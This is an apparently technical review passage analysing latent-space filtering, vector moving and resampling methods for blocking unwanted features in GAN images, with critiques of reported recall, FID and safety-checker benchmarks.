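Suppose that $p=0.1$ and $r=0.93$, the recall Panda and AP report for bangs with the SVM's direction in the generator's own latent space. Their tables don't give a false-rejection rate, so $f=0.1$ is an assumption. The undesired share of delivered images is then $0.007/0.817$, or about 0.9%. This is less than a tenth of the original 10%, but a random batch of 100 delivered portraits would have a 58% chance of containing at least one with bangs. To bring the share down to 0.1% with the same $f$, the filter would need a recall of about 99.2%.

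Prevalence matters as much as recall. In the StyleGAN that Moon and colleagues studied, 2.1% of faces had hats and 22% had beards. With the same recall and false-rejection rate as above, a hat filter would leave hats in 0.17% of the images it let through, and a beard filter would leave beards in 2.1%. About five in six of the images rejected by the hat filter would have been acceptable.

False rejections also increase the undesired share, because they remove acceptable images but not the undesired ones the filter missed. If $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while recall stays at 0.93, the share rises from 0.9% to 1.5%. If $f$ equals $r$, the share stays at $p$, and the filter does no better than discarding samples at random.

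A user who works in the input space can estimate $f$ without marking any more acceptable images. The threshold gives the total rejection rate $R$, and $R=pr+(1-p)f$, so

$$f=\frac{R-pr}{1-p}.$$

This requires estimates of prevalence and recall, and an error in either carries over to $f$.

### What a rejection costs

Filtering is a form of rejection sampling, a general method for sampling from one distribution by discarding some draws from another. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018), which applied the method to GANs, notes that it becomes inefficient when the two distributions differ greatly. To block a feature with prevalence $p$, even a perfect filter needs an average of $1/(1-p)$ draws for each image it delivers, or 1.11 draws when $p=0.1$. A filter that rejects a share $R$ of its draws needs $1/(1-R)$, which is 1.28 for the midpoint rule in the half-space example.

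The computation those extra draws take depends on whether the filter needs the finished image. A filter that works in the generator's own latent space can score a vector before the generator runs. Each rejection then takes one inner product, which is 512 multiplications for a face generator with 512 inputs, compared with billions to make an image. Scoring in $\mathcal W$ also requires running the mapping network, which is still small compared with the rest of the generator.

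Rejecting latent vectors can be much faster than generating images and then selecting among them. In a related method, Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2021, *Latent reweighting, an almost free improvement for GANs*) trained a small network to predict from a latent vector whether the image would be realistic, and rejected unpromising vectors before generation. A StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of churches took 11.7 milliseconds per image without rejection and 16.2 with it. A method that generated candidate images before selecting among them with a discriminator took 130 milliseconds. FAST should add less than the 4.5 milliseconds that latent rejection added, because it computes a single inner product instead of running a network.

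The inverter variant of FAST, which scores finished images, loses this advantage and must also run the inverter on every candidate. On a service that charges per picture, the user also pays for the rejected ones. Rejection adds few extra pictures when the unwanted feature is rare, but many when most outputs are unacceptable. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023) shows this for designs that must satisfy physical constraints. One accepted design took an average of 2.18 calls to the generator and the checking model combined when 92% of outputs were valid, and 33.17 when 6% were. The number of attempts also varies at random, so the user can't know in advance how long an acceptable output will take.

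A method described as rejection "in latent space" may still have to generate an image before rejecting it. *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (2020) describes a procedure that accepts or rejects latent vectors and makes images only from the accepted ones, but the acceptance probability depends on the discriminator's output for $G(z)$, so the program has to compute the image for each candidate first.

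Setting a very low threshold and redrawing after each rejection may take little extra compute, but it changes the mix of acceptable images. Suppose that half of all faces are male, that 10% of faces have the unwanted feature, and that the cosine between the feature's direction and the direction for "male" is 0.5. With flat boundaries, a perfect filter would reduce the share of men to 46%, because more men than women have the feature. The midpoint rule would reduce it to 42%, and a threshold of zero would reduce it to a third.

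## How well has latent filtering worked, and would checking the finished image do better?

Panda and AP tested FAST on two generators. With 40 marked pictures, the best versions caught more than 90% of generated faces with bangs. On handwritten digits, the method caught at most 71% of the unwanted ones, and some versions caught almost none.

### The experiments

Panda and AP tried to block fives and, separately, eights from the DC-GAN, which was trained on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They also tried to block bangs and hats from the StyleGAN2, which was trained on the 30,000 portraits of CelebA-HQ. The main runs used 20 undesired and 20 acceptable samples.

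The classifiers that stood in for the user were trained on large labelled datasets. The digit classifier was right on 99.07% of test images and the face classifier on 91.93%. The face figure seems to cover many attributes together, so it is little help in judging how accurately the classifier detects hats. In the StyleGAN that Moon and colleagues studied, 2.1% of faces had hats, so a classifier that always answered "no hat" would be right about 98% of the time. If a classifier wrongly labelled 1% of that generator's hatless faces "hat", about a third of all the faces it labelled "hat" would be hatless.

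The same classifiers also judged the results. A filter that reproduced a classifier's mistakes would therefore get credit for them.

Panda and AP tested eight latent filters that differed in three ways. The filters scored vectors in either the generator's original latent space or the space of a trained inverter, took their direction from either the mean difference or an SVM, and used the marked latent vectors with or without synthetic ones added. Panda and AP compared these filters with an image classifier trained on the same 40 pictures, with and without altered copies of each picture (augmentation). Each cell of the table gives recall first and AUC second.

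| Filter | Digit 5 | Digit 8 | Bangs | Hats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.19, 0.45 | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.20, 0.69 | 0.27, 0.45 |
| Image classifier, augmented | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.50 |
| Original space, mean difference | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.77, 0.84 |
| Original space, mean difference, augmented | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.78, 0.85 |
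| Original space, SVM | 0.67, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.82, 0.86 |
| Original space, SVM, augmented | 0.56, 0.57 | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.77, 0.84 |
| Inverter, mean difference | 0.11, 0.74 | 0.01, 0.61 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Inverter, mean difference, augmented | 0.12, 0.75 | 0.01, 0.59 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.89 |
| Inverter, SVM | 0.55, 0.83 | 0.11, 0.68 | 0.94, 0.93 | 0.74, 0.85 |
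| Inverter, SVM, augmented | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.12, 0.72 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.78, 0.86 |

On faces, all eight latent filters worked reasonably well, with recall between 0.74 and 0.94. On digits, recall depended far more on the filter. Filters in the original space had recall between 0.56 and 0.71, while those in the inverter's space reached at most 0.55 for fives and 0.12 for eights.

Panda and AP recommend the inverter with an SVM, with or without augmentation, because they find it has significantly better recall and AUC than the other filters in most cases. The recall figures don't support this. Other filters caught more fives, eights and hats, and the recommended pair let through almost nine in ten eights.

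### How many acceptable images did the filters reject?

A filter that rejects everything has a recall of 1, so recall means little without the false-rejection rate, which Panda and AP do not report. They do report accuracy, the share of all test images that the filter handled correctly, and this is enough for an estimate. If $p$ is the share of undesired images in the test set, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-rejection rate, then accuracy is

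$$A = p\,r + (1-p)(1-f), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = 1-\frac{A-p\,r}{1-p}.$$

The paper doesn't give $p$ either, but the reported accuracy and recall put an upper limit on it. A filter's accuracy $A$ is at most $1-p(1-r)$, the value with no false rejections, so $p$ can't exceed $(1-A)/(1-r)$. The augmented image classifier had an accuracy of 0.94 and a recall of 0.10 on eights, so eights made up at most about 7% of the test images. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 12% for fives and 37% for hats.

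For bangs, the limit is only 3% to 4%, which is surprising because about 15% of the real photographs in White's experiment had bangs. The face classifier may have counted only very clear cases, or the test images may not have been a random sample. The estimates below allow for either share.

| Feature and filter | Recall | Accuracy | Estimated false-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5, original space, mean difference | 0.69 | 0.60 | about 0.41 |
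| Digit 5, inverter, SVM | 0.55 | 0.85 | about 0.12 |
| Digit 8, original space, mean difference | 0.71 | 0.63 | about 0.38 |
| Bangs, original space, SVM | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.22 to 0.25 |
| Hats, original space, SVM | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.23 to 0.26 |

The bangs filter therefore rejected between a fifth and a quarter of acceptable faces. If 3.3% of faces had bangs, the filter would have cut that share to about 0.3% of the delivered images. It would also have discarded about a quarter of the faces the generator could make, and seven in eight of those would have had no bangs. A portrait company might accept this, since rejecting a vector takes almost no computation, if the lost faces are not concentrated in one group of people.

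The digit filters look much weaker in these terms. If a tenth of the generator's digits are fives, the mean difference in the original space would discard 44% of all output, and fives would still make up about 5.5% of the rest. The inverter with an SVM has lower recall, but it would leave almost the same share of fives, 5.4%, while discarding only 16% of output. The estimate for the inverter is rough because Panda and AP give its accuracy as 0.85 with a spread of 0.13.

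*UNO* (2025), a later paper on removing features by changing a generator's weights, measures the fraction of generated images that a classifier still labels as unwanted. It counts a feature as removed once this fraction falls below 2%. Its classifiers for MNIST and CelebA are about 98% accurate, so measurements below that cutoff would mean little. By the 2% standard, neither digit filter above comes close to removing the fives.

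### Why the image-quality scores mislead

Panda and AP also measured how closely each filter's output resembled that of an ideal filter. As the ideal output, they used the generator's images after the trained digit or face classifier had removed the undesired ones. They compared the two collections using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts each image to a list of numbers, and the FID measures how much the averages and covariances of these numbers differ between the collections. A lower score means the collections are more alike.

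The augmented image classifier had the best FID for bangs, 0.08, but it caught only 10% of bangs and its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The best latent filter had an FID of 2.31 and caught 93%. The classifier got the better FID because removing a rare feature changes a collection very little. A filter that rejects nothing delivers nearly the same mix of images as the reference, apart from the bangs, while a filter that removes bangs but also rejects a quarter of acceptable faces can change the mix of ages, hairstyles and poses.

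The same problem affects the digits. The filters with the best FIDs for fives and eights each had a recall of 0.12. Hats were the only case where the filter with the lowest FID caught most of the undesired images. The FID is useful for measuring how much a filter disturbs the acceptable images, but it can't rank filters unless they have similar recall. Some differences are also too small to interpret. For fives, the lowest FID was 0.63, with a reported spread of 0.97.

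Accuracy has a similar weakness. The inverter with the mean difference caught only 1% of eights, but its accuracy was 0.92 because most digits are not eights.

Two other measures, density and coverage, add little. Coverage is the share of reference images with at least one of the filter's images nearby, so it can't exceed 1, but the results for digit 8 include coverages of 1.01 and 1.10, which must be errors. Density stayed between 0.92 and 0.99 for every digit filter, including those that barely filtered anything.

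### More marks, or only undesired ones

Panda and AP repeated the experiments on fives and bangs with 40 and then 60 samples in each group. The runs with 60 used 120 marks in total, more than the limit of 100 they set for their own method.

| Filter | Marks per group | Digit 5: recall, AUC | Bangs: recall, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original space, mean difference | 20 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.91, 0.90 |
| | 40 | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.90, 0.92 |
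| | 60 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.93 |
| Inverter, mean difference | 20 | 0.11, 0.74 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| | 40 | 0.33, 0.75 | 0.93, 0.91 |
| | 60 | 0.39, 0.76 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Inverter, SVM | 20 | 0.55, 0.83 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| | 40 | 0.49, 0.77 | 0.93, 0.95 |
| | 60 | 0.72, 0.78 | 0.96, 0.97 |

Tripling the marks made little difference for bangs, where the results were already good. For fives in the original space, the direction improved slowly while recall stayed the same. In the inverter's space, the mean difference caught over three times as many fives with 60 marks per group as with 20, but its AUC rose by only 0.02, so most of that gain must have come from a lower threshold. The SVM's AUC for fives fell from 0.83 to 0.78, so the high figure for 20 marks may have been partly luck.

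Panda and AP also ran the method with 20 undesired samples and no acceptable ones. All eight filters caught between 96% and 99% of images with bangs, with AUCs from 0.88 to 0.94. For fives, filters in the original space caught 64% to 73%, and those in the inverter's space caught 25% to 39%. The paper gives no accuracy for these runs, so there is no way to estimate how many additional acceptable images the filters rejected.

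### The face results are better than forty marks should allow

The earlier calculation of what can be learned from 40 random marks was fairly close for digits but is much too low for bangs. It predicts an AUC of 0.64 in the face generator's input space if 10% of faces have bangs and 0.70 if 3% do, but Panda and AP measured 0.90 there with the mean difference.

Unusually clear examples could explain this gap only if they were very extreme. To reach an AUC of 0.90 with 20 marked samples per group, the true averages of the two groups would have to be about 3.7 units apart in the input space. A flat boundary produces averages that far apart only when fewer than one face in 3,000 lies beyond it. Both the marked samples and the test images would have to be that extreme, since extreme marked samples alone would not make ordinary bangs easier to recognise.

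With more marks, the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.90 with 20 marks per group to 0.92 with 40 and 0.93 with 60. If random error were the main limit, it would shrink quickly with more samples, and the AUC should reach about 0.95 with 40 marks and 0.97 with 60. Mistakes in the classifier's labels could also have limited the gains, but they would make the initial 0.90 even harder to explain. The small gains suggest that the direction was already nearly as good as it could get after 20 marks, as one would expect in a space where the vectors vary mainly along a few dozen directions. StyleGAN2's inner space $\mathcal W$ may be such a space, while its input space $\mathcal Z$ is not. The reported spreads of 0.04 are too wide to confirm this explanation.

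The paper's wording also leaves unclear which space produced the face results. Panda and AP draw new vectors from what is typically a normal distribution, which suggests $\mathcal Z$, but they also announce three latent spaces and list only two, so they may have lost one description in editing. The stated size of 512 doesn't distinguish $\mathcal Z$ from $\mathcal W$, because both have 512 dimensions in the standard design. Anyone who plans to use FAST on a service that exposes only the input vector should first check the released code or repeat the bangs experiment in $\mathcal Z$. Until then, the digit results are the safer guide to what such a user can expect.

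### Was the image classifier a fair opponent?

Panda and AP argue that an ordinary image classifier can't learn enough from a few dozen pictures, and their comparison seems to confirm this. Their classifier extracted features from each picture with a ResNeXt-50, a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. A small three-layer network then learned to separate undesired from acceptable pictures. In the augmented version, rotation, blur and other changes turned each picture into 64.

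Its results are so poor that the training probably failed. For fives and hats, its AUC was 0.45, which means it ranked images slightly worse than chance. With augmentation, it had a recall of 0.10 and an AUC of 0.50 for all four features, with almost no variation. A classifier that had learned anything would be unlikely to get identical scores for fives and hats. One possible cause is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Panda and AP set it to 0.07, 35 times the value they used for the two classifiers that supplied the labels.

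Augmentation raised the AUC by only 0.05 for fives and hats, to the level of chance, and lowered it for eights and bangs. For bangs, it fell from 0.69 to 0.50. These results don't match the text's description of "notable enhancements in the AUC score". Accuracy did improve, from 0.41 to 0.97 for bangs, mainly because the augmented classifier rejected far fewer images.

Even the AUC of 0.69 is doubtful. A recall of 0.20 means the classifier missed four in five faces with bangs. Unless bangs were very common in the test set, an accuracy of 0.41 means it also rejected more than half of the acceptable faces. A classifier with both error rates at the same threshold can have an AUC of at most about 0.56. The three figures are consistent only if about half the test images had bangs, and the augmented classifier's figures rule that out.

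The comparison therefore shows only that FAST beat a weak classifier. A fair test would give the same 40 pictures to a simple linear classifier on top of a large modern vision network, whose features already describe hair and clothing. It would also report recall for both methods at the same false-rejection rate.

Half of FAST's variants check the finished image, because they use an inverter, which takes that image as input. They differ from an ordinary image classifier mainly in their features, which come from a network trained to invert the generator instead of one trained to recognise objects. Both variants that Panda and AP recommend check the finished image.

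### Image checkers that need no marks from the user

If a classifier for the feature already exists, a user can run it on every image and withhold those it flags, instead of training a checker on 40 pictures. Panda and AP had two such classifiers, which supplied their labels. If the digit classifier was as accurate on generated digits as on real ones, it would probably have caught nearly all the fives with few false rejections. FAST's best recall for fives was 0.73.

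Companies offer ready-made checkers for harmful content. They range from small classifiers to vision-language models, which take both an image and text and can judge the image against a written policy. Their error rates vary widely. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared OpenAI's moderation system, Amazon's Rekognition and Google's ShieldGemma on AI-generated images. The table shows its results for violence.

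| Checker | Recall on violence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 68.6% | 0.94 |
| Amazon Rekognition | 63.4% | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma | 37.2% | 0.79 |

About 93% of the images that OpenAI's system flagged as violent were violent. Unless more than half of the test images were violent, its false-rejection rate was below 5%, compared with 22% or more for FAST on bangs. FAST had the higher recall, mostly because its threshold was looser. If the scores of desired and undesired images follow normal distributions with equal spread, a checker with an AUC of 0.94 could catch about 92% of undesired images at a false-rejection rate of 22%, almost exactly what FAST achieved on bangs. This shows that a commercial checker's low recall can reflect a cautious threshold, but it can't establish that the two methods are equally good, because violence and bangs are different problems.

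However, adjusting the threshold doesn't always help. For self-harm, OpenAI's system caught 14.9% of the harmful images, and 93.3% of the images it flagged were harmful. Rekognition caught 64.9% and ShieldGemma 58.5%, but only about 9% to 18% of the images they flagged were harmful. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* finds that the systems' weaknesses persist at every threshold.

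People also disagree about what is harmful. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators independently labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. Their agreement was strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and they settled their differences by discussion. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of images, the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and the Moderation API on 89.2%. The choice of checker therefore matters a lot, though these figures don't separate unsafe images that were missed from safe images that were flagged.

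Some newer image models can check their own pictures. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses a "unified" model, which both makes and interprets images, to sort the model's own output into safe and harmful examples. The paper reports that the model's judgements are consistent with human ones on common benchmarks. However, a model that can't recognise some kind of harm would also miss it in its own pictures.

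*FVH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that includes images whose harm is less obvious, evaluates five detectors (Llama Guard 4, LlavaGuard, ImageGuard, ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral). It measures both their recall and the share of harmless images they wrongly flag. If FAST had reported both figures, most of the calculations above would have been unnecessary.

Commercial safety checkers usually cover fixed categories such as violence and sexual content, so they would not help the portrait company whose client wants no hats. The company could instead ask a general vision-language model whether the person in each picture is wearing a hat. The model would not need marked pictures for training, so the company could use its 40 marks to test it. A test this small can expose a bad checker but can't prove that a checker is very good.

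### What an image check costs

However accurate an image check is, every rejected picture wastes a run of the generator. If making a picture costs $g$, checking it costs $c$, and the checker rejects a share $R$, each delivered picture costs

$$\frac{g+c}{1-R}.$$

With a latent filter on the input vector, the cost stays close to $g$.

If 3% of faces have bangs, a perfect image check needs an average of 1.03 generator runs per delivered face. If 80% of the output is unacceptable, it needs five, and skipping the bad latent vectors in advance would avoid most of those runs.

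The check itself adds proportionally more time when the generator is fast. A StyleGAN2 needs roughly 12 milliseconds to generate a face, and a vision-language model with billions of parameters can easily take many times longer to check it. A small classifier would add much less time. A diffusion model takes many steps to make each picture, so even a fairly large checker adds a smaller proportion to the total.

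A user who can see the latent vectors can also use an accurate image checker to build a better latent filter. The checker could label generated pictures automatically, which would remove the limit of 40 marks. Suppose that 3% of faces have the feature and the boundary in the input space is flat. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is then about 0.31 with 20 marks per group and 0.92 with 1,000. Collecting 1,000 undesired faces would take about 33,000 generated pictures, but the user would need to do this only once. The latent filter could then reject most bad vectors before generation, and the image checker would examine only the remaining pictures.

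## Can latent vectors be moved or resampled instead of rejected?

Rejecting a latent vector discards the whole picture along with the unwanted feature. If a client likes a face but not its hat, a filter can only provide a different face. Moving the vector may remove the hat and keep the face without drawing a new vector. Resampling can make hats rarer among the generated images.

### Moving a vector back to the threshold

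Suppose that a latent vector $z$ has a projection score $s(z)$ above the threshold $T$. The shortest move that brings the score down to $T$ goes straight back along the feature direction $d$:

$$z'=z-\bigl(s(z)-T\bigr)\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

The part of $z$ perpendicular to $d$ does not change. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $d=(2,1)$, $T=0.447$, and the vector $(0.5,0.5)$ scored 0.671, which is 0.224 too high. Scaled to length 1, the direction is $(0.894,0.447)$, so

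$$z'=(0.5,0.5)-0.224\,(0.894,0.447)=(0.3,0.4).$$

The new score is $(0.6+0.4)/2.236=0.447$, as intended. FAST rejects vectors that score exactly $T$, so a user needs to move them slightly further to pass the same filter.

Dividing by $\lVert d\rVert$ is essential. Moon and colleagues, who used moved vectors to make training targets for a new generator, print a formula that multiplies the excess score by the mean difference $d$ without this division. In the example, their formula would subtract $0.224\,(2,1)$ and give $(0.053,0.276)$, whose score is 0.171. This move is too long by a factor of $\lVert d\rVert = 2.236$.

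The error would be much larger in a face generator with 512 inputs, where a mean difference from 20 marks per group is typically about 7.5 units long. A vector one unit above the threshold would land 6.5 units below it. Random draws practically never score that low, and the generator has not been trained on vectors that do. If Moon and colleagues' code follows the printed formula and their mean difference was longer than 1, excessive moves may explain some of the side effects their participants noticed.

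### What moving does to the distribution

Moving vectors changes the proportions among acceptable images, whereas perfect rejection preserves them. Moving puts every vector above the threshold on the same flat boundary. In the two-dimensional example, a third of all vectors would have a score of exactly 0.447, which an ordinary draw has zero probability of producing. The images would still differ in other respects, but by this score they would all be equally close to showing the feature.

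If the threshold coincides with the true boundary, these pictures lie on the boundary between hats and bare heads, where a GAN is most likely to produce something malformed. A lower threshold leaves a margin. In the earlier example, where the feature occupies a half-space containing 10% of samples, the boundary is at 1.28 and the midpoint threshold is at 0.78, so moved vectors stop half a unit short of the boundary. However, the midpoint rule flags 22% of samples, and more than half of those were already acceptable. Moving changes the acceptable pictures unnecessarily, but rejecting would discard them.

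Moving a latent vector can also change whether the face is male or female. Suppose again that half of all faces are male and that the cosine between the feature's direction and the "male" direction is 0.5. With an exact threshold of 1.28, men make up 84% of the flagged faces before the move and 77% after it, so about 7% of flagged faces change from male to female. Men then make up 49% of the delivered faces, compared with 46% under perfect rejection. The 46% is correct for a generator that stops producing the feature, but a user who cares more about keeping the original balance of men and women might prefer the 49%.

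### Following a curved path with Hijack-GAN

A straight move assumes that one direction works everywhere in latent space. In Hijack-GAN, Wang and colleagues recompute the direction at every step. The small network that they train to predict labels from latent vectors acts as a proxy for the closed GAN. They can't differentiate the GAN, but they can differentiate the proxy. If $P_j(z)$ is the proxy's prediction for attribute $j$, its gradient $g_j(z)$ is the direction in which the predicted attribute increases fastest. To weaken the attribute, they take a short step the other way, then repeat from the new point:

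$$z^{(i+1)}=z^{(i)}-\lambda\,\frac{g_j(z^{(i)})}{\lVert g_j(z^{(i)})\rVert}.$$

The main tests used a step size $\lambda$ of 0.2 and 40 steps per path. To protect other attributes, each step follows the direction that changes attribute $j$ fastest while staying perpendicular to the other attributes' gradients. This applies the subtraction remedy for entanglement at every step.

Three fully connected layers were enough for a proxy of Progressive GAN, an older face generator. A proxy for StyleGAN's input space $\mathcal Z$ required eight, plus dropout to limit overfitting. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that $\mathcal Z$ is highly entangled and non-linear, which further suggests that a flat boundary may fit it poorly.

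The proxy needs far more data than FAST. For each attribute, half of the 200,000 samples had to show it, and Wang and colleagues discarded any image the classifier labelled with less than 90% confidence. At the 2.1% rate Moon and colleagues measured for hats, finding 100,000 pictures with hats would take at least 4.8 million generated pictures. Hu and Pang needed only about 50,000 pictures to train an acceptable copy of an entire GAN. A smaller proxy dataset might be enough, but Wang and colleagues found that the StyleGAN proxy benefited from more data.

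Wang and colleagues compared their curved paths with InterFaceGAN's straight ones, which follow one fixed direction. On Progressive GAN, the two performed similarly for eyeglasses and gender. On StyleGAN, the curved paths changed rare attributes such as blond hair and pale skin more effectively. Image quality fell with both methods. FID, which here measures distance from real photographs, rose from 11.14 for unedited StyleGAN images to 23.79 with curved paths and 26.70 with straight ones. With the constraint that protects other attributes, the figures were 14.90 and 21.46, respectively.

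These scores probably overstate the harm that blocking would do, because blocking a feature takes much shorter moves than editing. In the half-space example with a threshold of 0.78, flagged vectors would move 0.57 units on average, whereas forty editing steps of 0.2 cover 8 units. The appendix doesn't give the number of steps behind the FID scores, but editing of this kind usually pushes an attribute well past its normal range. Part of the rise in FID may also come from changing the same attribute in every face, since the collection then no longer resembles the real mix.

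Wang and colleagues tested Hijack-GAN for editing images, so they don't report how often a feature remained after an attempt to remove it. For smiles, the proxy's gradients predicted the effect of a step less accurately than InterFaceGAN's fixed direction did. Wang and colleagues suggest that discarding uncertain images made the proxy less reliable where ambiguous faces are common. This could be a problem for blocking, which has to work in that region to find the point at which the feature disappears.

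Following a gradient can also change the proxy's prediction without removing the feature from the image. When Moon and colleagues searched for latent vectors that would bring bangs back in a retrained generator, the search could have found images without bangs that the classifier guiding it mislabeled. They therefore counted bangs with a second classifier trained from a different random seed. A user of Hijack-GAN should likewise independently check the pictures generated from moved vectors. Instead of moving vectors, the user could also use the proxy as a latent filter with a curved boundary, rejecting any vector for which it predicts the feature.

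### Redrawing only the score

The simplest form of resampling applies to a flat boundary in the generator's own input space. Under a standard normal distribution, a vector's projection score is independent of everything perpendicular to $d$. The user can therefore keep the perpendicular part of a flagged vector and draw a new score $t$ from the part of the normal distribution below $T$:

$$t=\Phi^{-1}\bigl(u\,\Phi(T)\bigr),\qquad z'=z-\bigl(s(z)-t\bigr)\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

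where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With $u=0.5$, the vector $(0.5,0.5)$ in the earlier example gets a score of −0.42 and moves to about $(-0.48,0.01)$.

The resulting vectors have exactly the same distribution as those that pass the filter, but no vectors are rejected or pile up at the boundary. However, the average move is longer, so the new picture resembles the original less. The method also fails in StyleGAN's inner space, where scores along one direction may depend on the rest of the vector.

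### Fitting a new distribution to edited vectors

Tan, Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining*, combined moving, rejecting and resampling. They wanted a face generator to produce different groups of people equally often. Their method takes four steps:

1. Generate 50,000 faces and score them with a classifier. For each attribute, use the highest-scoring 2% and the lowest-scoring 2% to find the feature direction with a linear SVM.
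2. Take 2,500 random vectors for each group, such as older people with glasses, and move each one to a fixed distance of 3 units on the correct side of each boundary.
3. Generate the pictures and discard those that the classifier still assigns to the wrong group.
4. Fit a mixture of ten normal distributions to the remaining vectors and draw new vectors from it.

A user who wanted to block glasses could run this procedure for faces without glasses and sample only from the resulting mixture. The procedure doesn't need the discriminator or gradients through the generator. But Tan and colleagues work in StyleGAN2's inner space $\mathcal W$, which an ordinary service doesn't expose.

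Their imbalance score is 0 when an attribute appears in exactly half the images and the other attributes keep their usual proportions. For glasses, it fell from 0.246 to 0.0006, which puts the share of faces with glasses within two percentage points of half. The balancing is impressive, but the score can't measure leakage. If a tenth of the faces meant to have no glasses had them, and a tenth of those meant to have glasses didn't, the errors would cancel out.

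Tan and colleagues also removed each part of their method in turn.

| Version | Age and glasses | Gender and glasses | Race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0079 | 0.0013 | 0.0102 |
| No moving | 0.0497 | 0.0139 | 0.0292 |
| No classifier check | 0.0200 | 0.0053 | 0.0404 |
| No fitted mixture | 0.0122 | 0.0031 | 0.0267 |

Moving mattered most in two of the three tests. Tan and colleagues explain that it supplies more varied vectors for rare groups. Blocking rarely has that problem because the group to keep is usually the common one, as when 98% of faces already have no hat. The classifier check is more relevant to blocking. Without it, the imbalance for race and gender roughly quadrupled, evidently because many moved vectors had not crossed the boundary.

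The fitted mixture may also lose some variety. With ten components and at most 2,500 vectors, each component is fitted to at most 250 vectors on average, in a 512-dimensional space. A set of 250 vectors can vary in at most 249 dimensions, so the fit must either ignore the other dimensions or make assumptions about them.

### Learning which vectors deserve more weight

The network that Issenhuth and colleagues use to reject unrealistic images gives each latent vector a weight $w(z)$. The weights average 1, so multiplying the usual distribution $p(z)$ by them gives a new distribution, $q(z)=w(z)\,p(z)$. Training raises the weight of vectors whose images the discriminator scores as realistic, while the discriminator continues to learn from real photographs. To sample from $q(z)$, the program draws vectors from $p(z)$ and accepts each with probability $w(z)/m$, where $m$ is the largest allowed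 weight, so each accepted image takes $m$ draws on average.

The cap $m$ is necessary because the network could otherwise put all its weight on a few excellent images. The paper proves that, without a cap, it is optimal to concentrate on isolated points, one for each real training image. The generator would then produce almost no variety.

Training the weights doesn't require gradients through the generator, because the calculation treats the discriminator's rating of each image as an ordinary number. An outsider who can choose latent vectors could therefore use the method, and could train a new discriminator, but would need real images similar to the hidden training data. In the StyleGAN2 experiment, the weight network also took its input from the generator's mapping network, which an outsider normally couldn't access.

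For blocking, a user could replace the discriminator with a classifier for the unwanted feature. The real images would then be unnecessary. Issenhuth and colleagues did not try this, but their formula indicates how to set the cap. If undesired images make up a share $p_G(U)$ of the output, the cap should be

$$m=\frac{1}{1-p_G(U)}.$$

With this cap, if undesired vectors get zero weight, the weights can average 1 only if every acceptable vector gets the same weight $m$, as in perfect rejection. A higher cap would let the network give more weight to some acceptable images than to others.

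### Walking through latent space with a discriminator

*Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* replaces independent draws with a random walk. It defines an energy for each latent vector,

$$E(z)=-\log p(z)-\ell\bigl(G(z)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the logarithm of the discriminator's odds that the image is real. Low energy means that a vector is both likely under the usual distribution and gives a realistic picture. Each step moves a little way down the energy gradient and adds random noise:

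$$z_{i+1}=z_i-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla E(z_i)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n_i,$$

with step size $\varepsilon$ and normally distributed noise $n_i$. The noise stops the vectors from collecting at the points of lowest energy, which is where plain descent would take them. On CIFAR-10, the walk reduced the FID of a GAN from 21.7 to 15.42.

This method fails under black-box access. Computing $\nabla E$ requires gradients through both the discriminator and the generator, and an outsider normally has neither model's weights. A user could replace the discriminator's term with the log of a classifier's probability that the image is acceptable, but would still need the generator's gradients or a proxy for them.

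The walk would also take far more computation than blocking a rare feature justifies. With that classifier term, it samples from the same distribution as rejection, which accepts each picture with the classifier's probability. The experiments used up to 1,000 steps for each image, and every step ran the generator. If 90% of pictures are acceptable, rejection needs only about 1.1 generator runs for each accepted picture. The walk becomes competitive only when roughly one picture in a thousand is acceptable.

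### How the three operations compare

None of these experiments tested rejecting, moving and resampling on the same blocking task. The following calculation compares them for a feature in 10% of images, a direction 37 degrees off, and a threshold of 0.78 in the generator's input space.

| Operation | Undesired share of delivered images | Average draws per image | Average distance moved by flagged vectors |
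|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1 | |
| Reject | 2.3% | 1.28 | |
| Move to the threshold | 4.8% | 1 | 0.57 |
| Move to a score of 0 | 2.2% | 1 | 1.35 |
| Redraw the score | 2.3% | 1 | 1.73 |

Moving flagged vectors to the threshold lets through about twice as many undesired images as rejecting them. When the direction is inexact, lowering the estimated score by one unit lowers the true score by only 0.8, so some flagged vectors stay on the wrong side of the true boundary. Moving them further fixes this but changes the picture more. In a 512-dimensional space, 40 random marks give a much poorer direction. With that direction, moving vectors to the midpoint threshold would reduce hats from 5% to about 3.8%, and rejecting them would reduce hats to 3.0%.

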